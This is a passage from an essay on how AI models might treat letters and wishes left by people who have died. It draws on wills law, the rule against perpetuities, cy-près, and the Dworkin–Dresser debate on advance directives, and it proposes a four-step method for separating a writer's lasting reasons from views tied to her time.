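Lam imagines a country whose citizens can write a perpetual vote into their wills, which then counts in every future election. He thinks there are overwhelming moral reasons to reject this. The dead don't live under the laws they would vote for, and they can't learn about new technology or changes in society. A letter that carried a fixed weight in every future model would be much like a perpetual vote.

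Alexander's imagined electorate of all humans, living and dead, would face these problems, and an AI would also have to simulate the dead to cast their votes. The simulations of living people described earlier often drifted towards a typical person's answers, and nobody could check the simulated answers of the dead. For the billions of people who left no text, the AI would mostly be counting its own assumptions about human beings.

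It seems best to give the dead no vote on shared defaults but to protect their wishes about themselves. Everyone could still consider their arguments. Some questions concern the dead directly, such as whether models may simulate people who left no instructions. The living can't be neutral on that question, but they have some reason to be fair, because the rule they choose will eventually apply to them.

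### Why a will needs witnesses

Courts have long had to interpret documents whose authors can't answer questions. Under England's Wills Act of 1837, a will has to be in writing, and the person making it must sign it, or acknowledge the signature, in front of two witnesses. In "Classification of Gratuitous Transfers" (1941), the American legal scholars Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson identified three purposes of such formalities. A letter to future models could serve each of them in its own way:

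| Purpose | How a will serves it | How a letter could serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual: to show that the author meant it | A signing ceremony, which separates a decision from loose talk | A dated statement that this is her considered view and not a draft |
| Evidence: to preserve reliable proof | A signed document and people who saw the signing | A digital signature, or a copy that she gives to an archive |
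| Protection: to guard against pressure and fraud | Witnesses who gain nothing from the will | A witness with no stake in how models behave |

Gulliver and Tilson thought protection mattered less than it once had, since people no longer usually made their wills on their deathbeds. It may matter more for letters, because a chatbot can write a convincing essay in a dead woman's style, and she isn't alive to deny writing it. Gulliver and Tilson also warned courts against defeating a clear intention by treating formalities as ends in themselves. A model shouldn't ignore an unsigned letter, but it should be less sure who wrote it and whether the writer meant it.

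If someone dies without a will, the law distributes her property by a default rule. Lam quotes the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who justified this as an inference about what the dead person had probably wanted. The law treats a will, a deliberate document, as better evidence of her wishes, but a will can only give away what she owned. A model could likewise treat letters as a better guide than its general assumptions to what their writers wanted for themselves.

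The law also used to limit how long the dead could control their property. From the late seventeenth century, the rule against perpetuities confined that control roughly to the lifetimes of people already alive, plus 21 years, which in practice meant about a century. The heirs of Wellington Burt, a railroad industrialist who tied up his fortune out of spite, waited 91 years for it. Many places have since weakened or repealed the rule, including Delaware in 1995 for everything except real estate, and wealthy families can now set up trusts there that last forever. Lam would abolish the right to dispose of property after death. A writer who shares his worry could put an expiry date on her own letter.

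### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

An advance directive is a document in which someone sets out what medical treatment she would want if she became unable to decide. Like a will, it takes effect when she can no longer speak for herself, but she is still alive and may seem to want something different from what she wrote.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed painting, music and peanut butter sandwiches. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia. He distinguishes people's experiential interests, which are in enjoying life from day to day, from their critical interests, which are in living a life they consider good.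 He thinks Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, and concludes that respecting her autonomy means following the directive, even though she is happy.

Rebecca Dresser replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995). She pointed out that people who sign such directives may know little about what dementia is like, and can't revise their choices once they experience it. Many people also don't plan their lives as a coherent story. Most importantly, the woman who now exists enjoys her life and would lose it if the directive were followed. Dresser thinks the woman's present interests should carry far more weight than Dworkin allows.

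Death removes Dresser's strongest objection when a wish is only about its author, because there is no later self whose experience could conflict with the wish. But her objection applies fully to a dead writer's wishes about other people. Those who would live under the wishes are in Margo's position, except that they never signed anything. Dworkin's argument doesn't support such wishes, because it depends on a person's authority over her own life.

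Most patients have no directive that covers their situation, so doctors ask relatives. A review by David Shalowitz and colleagues in 2006 found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly only 68 per cent of the time. Other researchers had proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would infer a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics objected that statistics about other people don't reflect a patient's own reasons.

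Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposed adapting a language model to one patient's material, such as her earlier treatment decisions and writings. They argued that its predictions could be more accurate than those based on similar people, and could better reflect her values. In a reply in the same journal, Nathaniel Sharadin argued that such predictors are neither technically feasible nor ethically desirable.

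The interviews barely helped GPT-5 predict people's choices in dilemmas, which gives some support to the doubts about feasibility. A patient's emails probably seldom mention the decision her doctors face, either. A letter about ventilators or feeding tubes could be much more useful than ten years of messages about other things.

Even an accurate prediction isn't a decision by the patient. She might have wanted her husband to choose, and might have cared more about sparing him guilt than about getting the treatment she preferred. An advance directive could settle this by stating whether doctors may use a predictor, which texts it may be trained on, and who has the final say if her family disagrees with its prediction.

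### A text its author can no longer revise

While the writer of a letter is alive, she can answer questions, correct misreadings and change her mind. After she dies, she can no longer fill any gaps in the letter. Later models may also learn from summaries that earlier models wrote, so a small misreading can become the standard account of what she believed. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the original text and its date, and having models consult that text instead of summaries.

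Some of what she wrote will depend on facts that later change. Suppose a letter from 2026 contains two rules. The first is that no AI should advise old people about their medicines, because chatbots invent doses. The second is that a person should always be with old people when they receive bad news, because they may want a hand to hold. By 2070, AI systems may be more reliable about doses than any pharmacist. The first rule would then undermine the safety it was meant to protect. The second depends on what frightened people need, which will probably change much more slowly.

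A model could separate lasting reasons from views tied to their time by working through a letter in four steps:

1. Find the reason that the writer gives for each conclusion.
2. List the factual claims on which the reason depends, and check which of them are still true.
3. Look for the same reason in texts she wrote in other years and circumstances. A concern that appears in 1995 and again in 2025 is more likely to be a settled value than one that appears only during a single scare.
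4. Report what she wrote separately from any conclusion that the model draws from her reasons today.

The last step matters because this method is easy to abuse. A nineteenth-century opponent of votes for women may have relied on false beliefs about women's abilities, but he may also have thought that men ought to rule regardless of those abilities. If a model attributes everything objectionable in his work to his time, it will present modern opinions as his. A model that gives his values no weight has less reason to do this, because it can report his views accurately without acting on them.

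A writer can make her wishes easier to follow by stating which of them should still apply if the facts change, and why. When a charitable donor hasn't done so, courts can sometimes redirect the money to a purpose close to the original one, under a doctrine called *cy-près*. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. He died in 1861, and by the time a Massachusetts court decided the case in 1867, slavery was illegal throughout the country. Some of his relatives wanted the money, but the court directed it to helping people who had been enslaved.
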